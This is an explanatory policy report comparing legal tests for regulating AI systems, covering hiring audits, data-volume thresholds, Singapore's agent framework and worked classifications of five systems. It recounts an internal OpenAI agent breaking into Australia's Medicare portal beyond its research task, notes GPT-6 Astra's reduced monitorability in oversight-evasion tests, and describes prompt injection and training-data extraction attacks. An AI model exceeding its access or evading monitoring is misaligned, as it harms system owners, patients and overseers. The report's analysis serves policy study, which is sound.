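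The published audits looked unusually good. They compared groups by an impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of selection or high scores by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American discrimination law traditionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients paid for an audit but chose not to publish it. An employer has a reason to hide a bad result even though the city's law sets no minimum ratio, because a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination case.

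The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The study also took place within five months of the law's start, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's first two years of enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The Cornell study had met the same difficulty.

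A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives figures from the audit. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The agency received only two complaints in two years, and just 3 of 12 test calls to the city reached the right place. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised changes. Better complaint handling will have a limited effect, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists.

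### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Several of these laws assume that a person who reviews an automated output will catch its mistakes. Research gives mixed support for this.

The best evidence that people can catch an AI system's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could also draw on the caller's account and other records, which probably helped.

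A hiring experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) was less encouraging. In it, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured particular racial groups. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, but when the recommendations were severely biased, they followed them about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, so the exact figure may not apply to real hiring.

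Reviewers can also make a good system's results worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, but when managers overruled its recommendations more often, their hires left sooner. Staying longer is only one measure of a good hire, and the study doesn't show whether the managers' choices were fairer.

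A legal test therefore shouldn't assume that having a reviewer protects people. The rate at which reviewers overrule the system isn't enough evidence either, because a reviewer who changes 1% of decisions may be checking a very accurate system or may not be paying attention. A regulator could learn more by having an employer insert known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. The Allegheny result also supports Colorado's requirement that reviewers look at primary evidence, and is a reason to doubt SB 947's allowance for corroboration from the system's own data.

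### Why simple scoring software is covered and a frontier model may not be

A decision-based test can cover very simple software. Suppose a lender fits a statistical formula with 20 variables to the records of a million past borrowers. Training it might take about 10^10 operations, a thousand-trillionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The formula can keep thousands of people from getting a mortgage, so Colorado's law would cover it, and so would Article 22 if the lender followed its results automatically. The EU's high-risk list is slightly narrower in this respect because it covers only systems that count as AI, and a scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand probably wouldn't qualify.

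The same test can miss even the most capable model. A model that finds unknown flaws in a power company's software or designs a pathogen makes no decision about anyone's loan, job or medical care. The EU's list includes AI used as a safety component in managing electricity supply, but that covers systems the operator installs, not a model an attacker uses. These laws are meant to protect people from unfair or unexplained decisions, and they would need a separate test to cover catastrophic misuse.

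Colorado's law exempts general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. If a landlord uses a chatbot to rank rental applicants, the exemption no longer applies, and the landlord owes them notices and explanations. The ten-person firm that sells a hiring assistant would have duties as a developer under the same law, and the employers who buy it would have duties as users. The large company that trained the underlying model would probably have none, unless it had designed or marketed the model for such decisions.

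## Does access to sensitive personal data make a system powerful?

A simple lending formula can affect thousands of people because the lender holds their financial records. A legislature could therefore cover any system with access to the health, financial, biometric or genetic data of enough people. None of the frontier AI laws compared in earlier sections does this, but privacy and national security laws already impose duties based on the type and quantity of data, and they give some idea of how such a threshold would work.

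### Three kinds of access

A hospital could give AI access to patient records in several ways. It could train a model on two million old records. A doctor could paste one patient's letter into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Or the hospital could give an agent a login to its database to look up whatever a task requires.

| Kind of access | Who controls it | When it begins | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
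| Data used in training | The developer | During development | Deleting the source files may not be enough, because the model may have memorised some of them |
| Data given to a system in use | The user, or the company that runs the product | When somebody supplies the data | With the session, unless the system stores the data |
| Data an agent can reach through its tools | Whoever sets the agent's permissions | When somebody connects the tools | When somebody withdraws the permissions |

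Attackers can sometimes get personal data out of a trained model. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, reviews two ways of doing this. In data extraction, an attacker queries a model until it reproduces text from its training data. Carlini and colleagues recovered passages word for word this way, including personal information. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker never sees the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was included would reveal the diagnosis.

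Some agents also have a memory that carries data a user supplies from one session to the next. Wang and colleagues recovered private information from such a memory just by sending the agent queries.

An agent with tools may have access to records it never opens. If a hospital's agent can search two million records and reads three, a law could count either the records it read or all the records it could reach. The larger number is a better guide to how much could go wrong. It is also easier to establish in advance, because the hospital knows which database it connected.

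### Data thresholds in existing law

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited deals that would give "countries of concern", such as China, Russia and Iran, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), defines "bulk" with numerical thresholds that vary by type of data.

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
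|---|---|
| Human genomic data (DNA sequences) | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

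If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The rule adds up all deals between the same two parties over the previous 12 months, so a seller can't avoid it by splitting a dataset into small batches. Anonymised or encrypted data still counts. The rule covers some data about government staff and sensitive government sites in any amount.

China also sets volume thresholds for companies that send personal data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) set separate limits for sensitive data, and Faegre Drinker's *China Releases New Regulation on Cross-Border Data Transfers* summarises the limits for ordinary data. The main requirements for companies that don't run critical infrastructure are as follows.

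| People whose data the company has exported since 1 January | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | Exempt | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Exempt | Government security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Government security assessment |
| More than 1 million | Government security assessment | Government security assessment |

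According to JD Supra's *No longer in limbo*, the regulator first proposed exempting exports of ordinary data on fewer than 10,000 people, then raised the limit to 100,000 to make compliance easier. Free-trade zones can also draw up their own lists of restricted data.

The period over which a rule counts people can matter as much as its numerical threshold. Suppose a company sends a foreign partner the health records of 9,000 people in December and of another 9,000 in January. The American method adds the two batches, and the total of 18,000 is well over its threshold of 10,000. The Chinese count restarts on 1 January, so neither batch reaches 10,000.

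Both sets of thresholds govern transfers, and neither measures the power of a model. The American rule applies only when a country of concern, or a person or company linked to one, gets access through a data sale or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. In one of its examples, the rule prohibits a US company with a self-driving car platform from selling bulk location data to a parent company that is based in a country of concern and wants the data to develop AI. If an American company with no such links used the same data in the United States to train the same AI, the rule wouldn't apply, however capable the AI was. Data can also exceed the threshold when no AI is involved, as a spreadsheet of 150 people's genomes does.

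A drafter could borrow these rules' idea of weighting data by type. Under the American thresholds, one person's genome counts as much as the linked identifiers of 1,000 people. A law on AI systems could use similar weights, though it would have to justify them for harms other than foreign espionage.

### Duties that depend on the type and scale of data

Data protection law comes closer to regulating systems, because it covers what an organisation does with data as well as where it sends it. Article 9 of the EU's GDPR prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The prohibition applies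 even to a single record. Financial data isn't on the list, although the American rule counts it as sensitive.

Article 35 of the GDPR also makes scale a factor. It requires an organisation to assess the impact on people before beginning any processing likely to put their rights at high risk. Large-scale use of special-category data, large-scale monitoring of public places and the most significant automated decisions always require an assessment. The GDPR gives no figure for "large scale", but its preamble indicates that one doctor's patient files normally don't qualify. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

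Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required businesses to carry out a risk assessment if they process sensitive personal information, with an exception for some routine staff administration. They must also do so if they use personal information to train certain technologies, including facial recognition and systems for making significant decisions about people. The assessment requirement has no minimum number of records, but state privacy law covers only businesses above certain limits, such as those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households. A separate requirement to have a cybersecurity audit applies to businesses above the law's revenue limit that process the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers in a year.

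These triggers work reasonably well because they impose a fairly light duty. A law that used them to decide who must publish a safety framework, undergo outside evaluations and protect against theft of model weights would put a far heavier burden on an ordinary clinic.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has considered how data access affects the risk of AI agents. It launched a framework as guidance for organisations in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current text, the media and communications regulator's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), lists nine factors for organisations to consider before they use an agent.

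| Factors that affect how much harm a failure does | Factors that affect how likely a failure is |
|---|---|
| The field and the use | The agent's level of autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | The complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
| The scope of the agent's actions, including whether it can change data or only read it | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
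| Whether its actions are reversible | The complexity of the whole system |

The data factor is "whether the agent can access sensitive data, such as personal information or confidential data". This is broader than sensitive personal data, since it includes trade secrets. According to the framework, the risk is higher if the agent can also store the data between sessions in persistent memory. The framework doesn't set a threshold for the number of records, and it describes its list as non-exhaustive.

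Access to sensitive data appears only in the left-hand column. IMDA therefore treats it as making a failure worse, and doesn't suggest that it makes an agent more capable or more likely to fail. This is a good reason to doubt that data access alone could define powerful AI. It can still help an organisation decide how much freedom to give an agent, and the framework recommends considering it for this purpose together with the importance of the task.

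### The case for a data test

The argument for going further than Singapore is that a system's power over people depends partly on the data it has about them. Surveillance is the clearest example. Suppose a government has access to the messages of ten million people, who each write 1,000 words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 83,000 readers to keep up. A modest language model could replace them, and the government could use it to find critics across the country. A compute threshold might miss that model, and a capability threshold for weapons or hacking probably would too.

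Personal data can also make a system better at manipulating people. A system with information about someone's debts, illness or loneliness can use it to choose the message most likely to sway them and when to send it. Even a system without access to a database can collect this information in conversation. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues, describes chatbots that try to draw out personal information with questions that seem harmless.

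Data access also means that one failure can expose millions of people to harm at once. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches in Australia, including a 2024 attack on the electronic prescription service MediSecure that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. Agents add new ways for data to leak, because hidden instructions in a web page can make an agent send out records, and agents that work together may pass data to one with weak security.

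The MediSecure case supports strict duties for anyone who stores health records. It gives weaker support for using data access to define powerful AI, because the danger came from the stored records, which were held by an ordinary prescription service. The surveillance argument is stronger because the model turns data that nobody had time to read into knowledge about individuals. But that danger depends on who has the data and what they want to do with it. A hospital that uses the same model to search its own records for drug interactions has just as much sensitive data but a much better purpose.

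### Sensitive traits in ordinary text

A data test assumes that regulators can tell sensitive data from other data. Language models make this harder because they can infer personal traits that nobody has stated. Staab and colleagues tested this with comments from 520 real Reddit users. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), people first labelled each profile with the user's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. The researchers then asked several models to identify these eight attributes from the comments.

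Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time, and that the best result with three guesses was 95%. They estimated that the models did the work 240 times as fast as a person, at about a hundredth of the cost. Anonymising the text first didn't give effective protection, and neither did the training meant to make the models refuse harmful requests.

These results are limited as evidence for a legal test. The labels came from human readers, so the scores mostly show that models agree with careful people. According to the survey, the risk isn't unique to language models, which mainly make such inferences quicker. None of the eight attributes is by itself a special category under the GDPR, though a birthplace can suggest ethnic origin and a partner's sex can suggest sexual orientation.

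More recent work shows that this kind of inference can take very little computing power. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) converted Reddit comments into numbers and trained simple classifiers on them, including logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The classifiers often identified traits such as gender and country of origin better than a naive guess, though results varied widely between forums. But a classifier can beat a naive guess and still be of little use to an investigator interested in one user. If 70% of a forum's users are men, guessing "man" every time is right 70% of the time, and a classifier that is right 75% of the time is only slightly better. Even so, a law covering every system that can infer a sensitive trait would apply to systems far less advanced than frontier models.

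European law already treats some inferred data as sensitive. A Lithuanian rule required officials to publish their partners' names, and in August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this fell under Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers sensitive data, because a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. If an AI law defined sensitive data this broadly, almost any large collection of messages might qualify, and any model that reads them might meet a threshold based on access to such data.

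Regulators could restrict what a system infers about people instead of what data it can access. The EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A provider doesn't need to count records to tell whether its product does this. The ban doesn't cover inferences from text, where it would be harder to enforce because a general chatbot can make such a guess whenever a user asks.

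### Harmless systems with sensitive records

The more practical objection is that a threshold based on data access would cover too many systems. A dental chain's appointment software may hold the health records of 12,000 patients, more than the US threshold for bulk health data. Pharmacy label printers, payroll programs and fitness apps also handle sensitive data. Many of these products contain no AI, but software companies are adding language models to them, often just to summarise notes or answer questions about opening hours.

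A system can also have access to very sensitive data but little freedom to act. IMDA describes one at Bank of Singapore, where agents read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. The agents do narrow tasks and start only when a set procedure calls for them. Staff check and approve the result. A test based on data access would rate this system as highly as an agent that could read the same documents and also move the clients' money.

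A threshold based on personal data would also miss powerful systems, which is a worse flaw than covering weak ones. A developer could build the most capable hacking system in the world without training on any personal data. The revoked US order did use data type to identify a danger when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but the concern was what those models could learn to design, not whose records they contained.

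### The Medicare portal

A system's access to data can also change while it is running. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

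OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

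A data-access test would probably have missed this agent at every stage. Before the run, nobody had given it sensitive personal data or login access to any. The non-public files it reached during the breach apparently included none about identifiable patients, so a count of sensitive records would have stayed at zero. The incident is still alarming because the agent might have used the same method on a server that held patient records.

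A legislature could try to close this gap with a broad definition of access. The US bulk-data rule defines access to include the "ability to obtain" data. If an AI law used those words without tying them to a particular transaction or database, they could cover any agent with an internet connection and enough skill to break into a poorly protected server. The test would then depend on the agent's hacking ability and whether it stops when refused access, and regulators would do better to measure those directly.

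Regulators also couldn't rely on finding out quickly. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the incident internally by 12 August, but it didn't notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

### Limits on permissions

Supporters of a data test can answer that most agents use only the access somebody gives them, which makes data access easier to control than a model's abilities. IMDA's framework recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. An agent that books hospital appointments needs names and free time slots but not diagnoses. The framework also advises that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person it acts for.

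An instruction in the agent's prompt not to open a file is a weak control, because the agent may ignore it or an attacker may override it. IMDA prefers access controls that make the file impossible to open with the agent's credentials. Operators can also stop an agent from widening its own access. The framework describes how Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, but the company doesn't let it change permissions or security settings.

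A law could put duties on whoever connects an agent to sensitive records. That organisation knows which database it has opened, how many people the database covers and whether the agent can change or export the data. The law could require it to give a regulator an impact assessment, activity logs and proof that the limits on the agent's access work. These duties would apply to a hospital's agent even if its model was small, and nobody would have to classify the model as powerful.

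The technology for such limits is still incomplete. According to IMDA, current systems usually grant fixed permissions to a single identity, and they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights or creates other agents to help it. Permissions also protect only the data of the organisation that sets them. OpenAI could have restricted its agent's internet access, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no control over this and had to rely on its own security. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

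## How would five systems be classified under each criterion?

A system often meets some of the tests but not others. This section applies all six tests to five systems. Three are real: OpenAI's closed flagship model GPT-6 Astra, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the DNA model Evo 2. The other two, a bank's credit-scoring formula and a personal assistant agent, are invented but ordinary.

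### What is known about each system

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said the training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. At the speed of an Nvidia H100 and 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in three days and 10^26 in 29 days. Astra's chips are newer and faster, so the model is almost certainly above both thresholds. Press figures need some care, though, because PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* refers to GPUs in the headline but "server racks" in the text, and one rack of the type it names holds 72 GPUs.

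OpenAI reports capability scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. The company is also far above every size threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025.

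DeepSeek released V4-Flash alongside the larger V4-Pro. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the numbers needed for the short formula. Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's revenue is unknown.

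Training Evo 2 took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Its developer, the Arc Institute, is a non-profit research organisation. The model produces DNA sequences and takes no actions. It is uncertain how much the model could help someone design a pathogen.

The bank has customers in Europe and Colorado and earns $5 billion a year. It fitted a formula with 20 variables to the financial records of a million past borrowers, which took about 10^10 operations. The bank uses the formula to automatically refuse any applicant who scores below a cut-off.

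The assistant comes from a start-up that earns $2 million a year. It reads and sends its owner's email, opens her health records and books appointments, and asks for her approval only before it spends money. This puts it at about level 4 on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. Its base model resembles a European Commission example with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens using 3.7 × 10^23 operations.

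### The six answers

The table classifies each system described above as its developer or operator supplies it, before a customer connects it to anything else. "State laws" means the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| System | Compute | Capability | Developer size | Autonomy | Decision role | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes: almost certainly above the EU and state lines | Yes: EU presumption. US designation unknown | Yes: state laws | No legal line. Level depends on the settings | No | No |
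| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No: below the EU's 10^25 | Open: the EU could designate it | No: state laws. Revenue unknown | No legal line. Level depends on the product built on it | No | No |
| Evo 2 | No: below the EU's 10^25. Above its 10^23, but probably not general-purpose | No legal line for DNA models | No: state laws. Revenue unknown | No legal line. Takes no actions | No | No known personal records |
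| Bank's formula | No | No: not a general-purpose model | No: state laws, despite its revenue | No legal line. Applies one fixed rule | Yes: GDPR Article 22, Colorado, EU high-risk list | US bulk-data figure: yes. GDPR Article 9: no |
| Personal assistant | No: below the EU's 10^25 | No: far behind the leading models | No: state laws | No legal line. About level 4 | No | US bulk-data figure: no. GDPR Article 9: yes |

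Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties take effect in December 2027. The US bulk-data threshold of 10,000 people for health or financial records applies only if the data goes to a country of concern.

### Errors and differences of aim

A test makes an error when it gives the wrong answer about the harm it is meant to prevent. If a compute threshold misses a small model that can break into a power company's network, that is an error, because lawmakers adopted such thresholds with attacks like this in mind. If it misses a formula that refuses mortgages unfairly, it has a different aim, and some other rule should deal with the formula. Each test in the table has its own target:

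- Compute and capability thresholds are for large-scale harm from a model's abilities, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- Size thresholds are for risks inside the companies that build the leading models, and they also spare small firms the cost of compliance.
- An autonomy threshold would be for harmful actions that nobody checks in time.
- Decision tests are for unfair or unexplained treatment of individuals.
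- Data tests are for the exposure and misuse of personal records, or, in the case of the US bulk-data rule, for foreign espionage.

Tests can safely target different harms only if another rule covers the harms each test leaves out. Otherwise, the law has a gap even though each test works as intended.

**GPT-6 Astra.** The decision and data tests don't cover Astra as OpenAI supplies it, because they address uses such as deciding who gets a loan, rather than capabilities such as Astra's ability to attack well-defended computers. If the bank replaced its formula with Astra, the decision tests would apply to that use, and most of the duties would fall on the bank.

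The lack of an autonomy line is more of a problem. Astra works inside software instead of advising a person. In a demonstration described by Axios, it built a 3D game while handling other tasks, including booking a tennis court. A law that applied from level 4 upward would exempt Astra whenever a user required approval for each step. That exemption would be right if the approvals gave the user real control. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitorability serious. OpenAI added that the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

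**DeepSeek-V4-Flash.** Whether the compute test misclassifies Flash depends on which models the law is meant to cover. The EU's category is for models that match the most advanced ones. DeepSeek claims that Flash, with enough time to reason, performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, though it is weaker on general knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated Pro in April 2026, and its results are a reason to discount that claim. DeepSeek's own results put Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and some were not public. Pro scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's hacking benchmark, against 71% for GPT-5.5. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task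 were about 12 times Pro's.

If Flash is no better than Pro, it is well behind the leading models, and a test meant for the frontier should exclude it, but a law meant to cover every model with the hacking ability of a 2025 flagship might need to include it. The Commission has left both options open. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the Commission should supplement the threshold with measures of capability, and that the AI Office can designate models on that basis.

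Pro is harder to classify under the compute test. Another 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of its pre-training compute, would take it over the EU threshold, and that amount is within the range Heim and Koessler give for fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one final model to imitate them. The Commission's rules count the final model's training but not the specialists'. Without DeepSeek's records, an outsider can't tell whether Pro is over the threshold.

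The classification matters because open models without systemic risk have lighter duties. According to the European Commission, a developer that releases such a model under a genuinely free licence, without charging for it, doesn't have to write technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption, so DeepSeek could owe very different duties for two models that it built in much the same way and released together.

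**Evo 2.** No test in the table covers Evo 2, although training it took almost as much compute as training Flash. Both exceed the EU's indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, but only Flash produces language. Evo 2 is closer to the European Commission's examples of models outside the category, such as one trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or predict the weather.

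The EU's test excludes Evo 2 as intended, because it applies to general-purpose models. Evo 2 would have exceeded the American threshold for biological models, but that threshold ended when the order containing it was revoked. If Evo 2 could give real help to someone designing a pathogen, AI law has a gap, though rules on laboratories and dangerous organisms might fill part of it. If it couldn't, excluding it is correct. Neither the amount of compute nor the kind of training data is enough to determine which is true.

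Evo 2's classification could also change with a new use. If a clinic used the model to interpret patients' mutations and decide their treatment, the decision and data tests might both apply to the clinic.

The compute and decision-role criteria classify the bank's formula differently because they have different aims. A refused mortgage does the applicant the same harm whether the lender used a 20-variable formula or a frontier model. A threshold based on revenue alone would be over-inclusive here, since the bank hasn't built a frontier model.

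The decision test may also err by treating identical systems differently depending on when they entered service. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in service when the EU duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank starts using its formula in November 2027 and doesn't change it, the high-risk duties won't apply. A competitor that introduces an identical formula in January 2028 will have to meet all of them, although applicants face the same risk at both banks. Legislators may have accepted this to spare existing products. The GDPR applies to both banks.

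The two data tests classify the bank and the personal assistant in opposite ways. The bank meets the US test because it has records on far more people than the threshold, but it falls outside the GDPR test because financial data isn't a special category. The assistant has records on only one person, too few for the US test, but they are health records, which Article 9 of the GDPR covers with no minimum number. The results differ because the US test is aimed at foreign intelligence services, which have more use for a million records than for one, while the GDPR test protects individuals, and a patient can be harmed by the exposure of a single file.

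The count also depends on whether a regulator looks at one agent or at the company. With 20,000 subscribers, each copy of the assistant can reach only one person's records, but the start-up holds twice the US figure if it stores all the records on its servers. If each owner runs the assistant on her own computer, the start-up may hold no records, and the GDPR's exemption for household activities probably covers the owner.

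Compute is a poor guide to the danger here. The start-up could switch to another of the Commission's example models, which has more than twice as many parameters but was trained on far fewer tokens. Its training took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23, but the assistant could still read the same email and records.

The most serious danger is probably that someone sends the owner an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards her health records to the sender. This depends on the combination of data and permissions. Article 9 covers whether the start-up may process the records, but no law in the table limits what the assistant may do with them unsupervised. The EU's transparency rules do apply. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, whatever the size of the model.

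### Which tests agree

In the pairwise comparisons, a system counts as covered by a test only if the table has a "yes", and it counts as covered by data access if it meets either of the two data tests. Autonomy has to be left out because it has no legal threshold.

Compute and developer size give the same result for all five systems, mostly because the state laws apply their revenue test only to companies above the compute threshold. If revenue were the only condition, the two criteria would give different results for the bank. Compute and capability also give the same result for all five, partly because the EU presumes high capability from compute. Their results would differ for Flash if the Commission designated it.

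Data access agrees least with compute, capability and developer size. It gives the same result as each of them only for Flash and Evo 2, which none of the four criteria covers. Compute and decision role agree on three systems, but neither covers any of the three. Counting shared exclusions as agreement makes such pairs look more alike than they are, since compute covers none of the systems that decision role or data access covers.

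The decision-role and data-access criteria classify four of the five systems the same way and differ on the assistant. That result depends heavily on the data test a legislature chooses. The two criteria would agree on all five systems if the legislature used only the US figure, and on three if it used only Article 9.

### Limits of the comparison

These counts can't show how often the tests disagree in general, because the five systems were chosen for their differences. Replacing Evo 2 and the assistant with two more closed flagship models would make compute, capability and developer size look like reliable substitutes for one another. If a second bank's system replaced Astra, the compute test would cover none of the five.

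Even a random sample of five would be too small. If two tests gave the same result for all five systems, their true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 55%. In a larger random sample, the tests would give the same result for nearly every system, because most AI products are more like spam filters than like Astra and no test covers them. Sampling only systems that at least one test covers would be more useful, but nobody has a full list of those, because developers of closed models keep their compute figures private and a user can change an agent's permissions in a minute.

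## How can criteria be combined and kept up to date?

Every test compared so far misses some dangerous systems and covers some harmless ones. Combining tests can reduce one kind of error but usually increases the other. A law also needs a way to update its thresholds, because training methods and computing prices can change substantially within two years, while most statutes stay the same for much longer.

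### "And", "or" and filters

A law that joins two tests with "or" covers any model that meets either test, while one that joins them with "and" covers only models that meet both.

Suppose there are 100 models on the market and 5 are dangerous. A compute test flags 4 of the 5, along with 10 of the 95 harmless models. A capability test also flags 4 of the 5, but only 2 of the harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of being flagged by both, so an "and" rule covers 3.2 of the 5 on average. An "or" rule misses a dangerous model only if both tests miss it, which has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance, so it covers 4.8 on average. The table gives these averages, with the lowest and highest possible numbers in brackets.

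| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 5) | Harmless models covered (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 4 | 10 |
| Capability alone | 4 | 2 |
| Compute and capability | 3.2 (3–4) | 0.2 (0–2) |
| Compute or capability | 4.8 (4–5) | 11.8 (10–12) |

Compared with the capability test alone, the "or" rule covers 0.8 more dangerous models and 9.8 more harmless ones. The extra coverage is worthwhile if developers of covered models only have to file a short report, but not if they have to stop development.

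A law can also use a cheap test to decide which models need an expensive one. If only models above the compute line are tested for capability, and the law covers those that meet the capability threshold, it covers the same models as under the "and" rule. But the regulator needs only 14 capability evaluations instead of 100. At $500,000 each, that costs $7 million instead of $50 million.

The weakness of such a filter is that any dangerous model it misses is never evaluated. The compute test missed one of the 5 dangerous models, so the law can cover at most 4, even if the capability test becomes perfect. Lowering the compute line would help. If a lower line flagged all 5 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones, the regulator would have to evaluate 35 models, but would find 4 of the dangerous ones on average instead of 3.2.

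Random checks below the compute threshold would help much less. If the regulator evaluated 10 of the 86 models the compute test didn't flag, it would have about a 9% chance of finding the dangerous one. It would do better to choose models for a reason, such as a report that a small model had learned from a much larger one.

### Why the errors overlap

In practice, two tests rarely make independent errors, because the same feature of a model can cause both to fail. For example, a small model trained mostly on DNA uses little compute and would also do badly on general benchmarks, so a rule covering models that meet either test would still miss it. EU law presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high capability, so the capability test adds no information about that model unless the developer contests the presumption.

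An "or" rule, which covers a model that meets any one of several criteria, is most useful when the tests miss different models. For example, a compute threshold may miss a model distilled from a large one, while a hacking test could catch it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that partly redundant measures, such as parameter count and training dataset size, can still be useful as a backup to compute. A regulator who knows both measures can recalculate the compute figure a company reports. However, because they rise and fall with compute, they would probably add few dangerous models to an "or" rule.

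### SB 1047 moved from "or" to "and"

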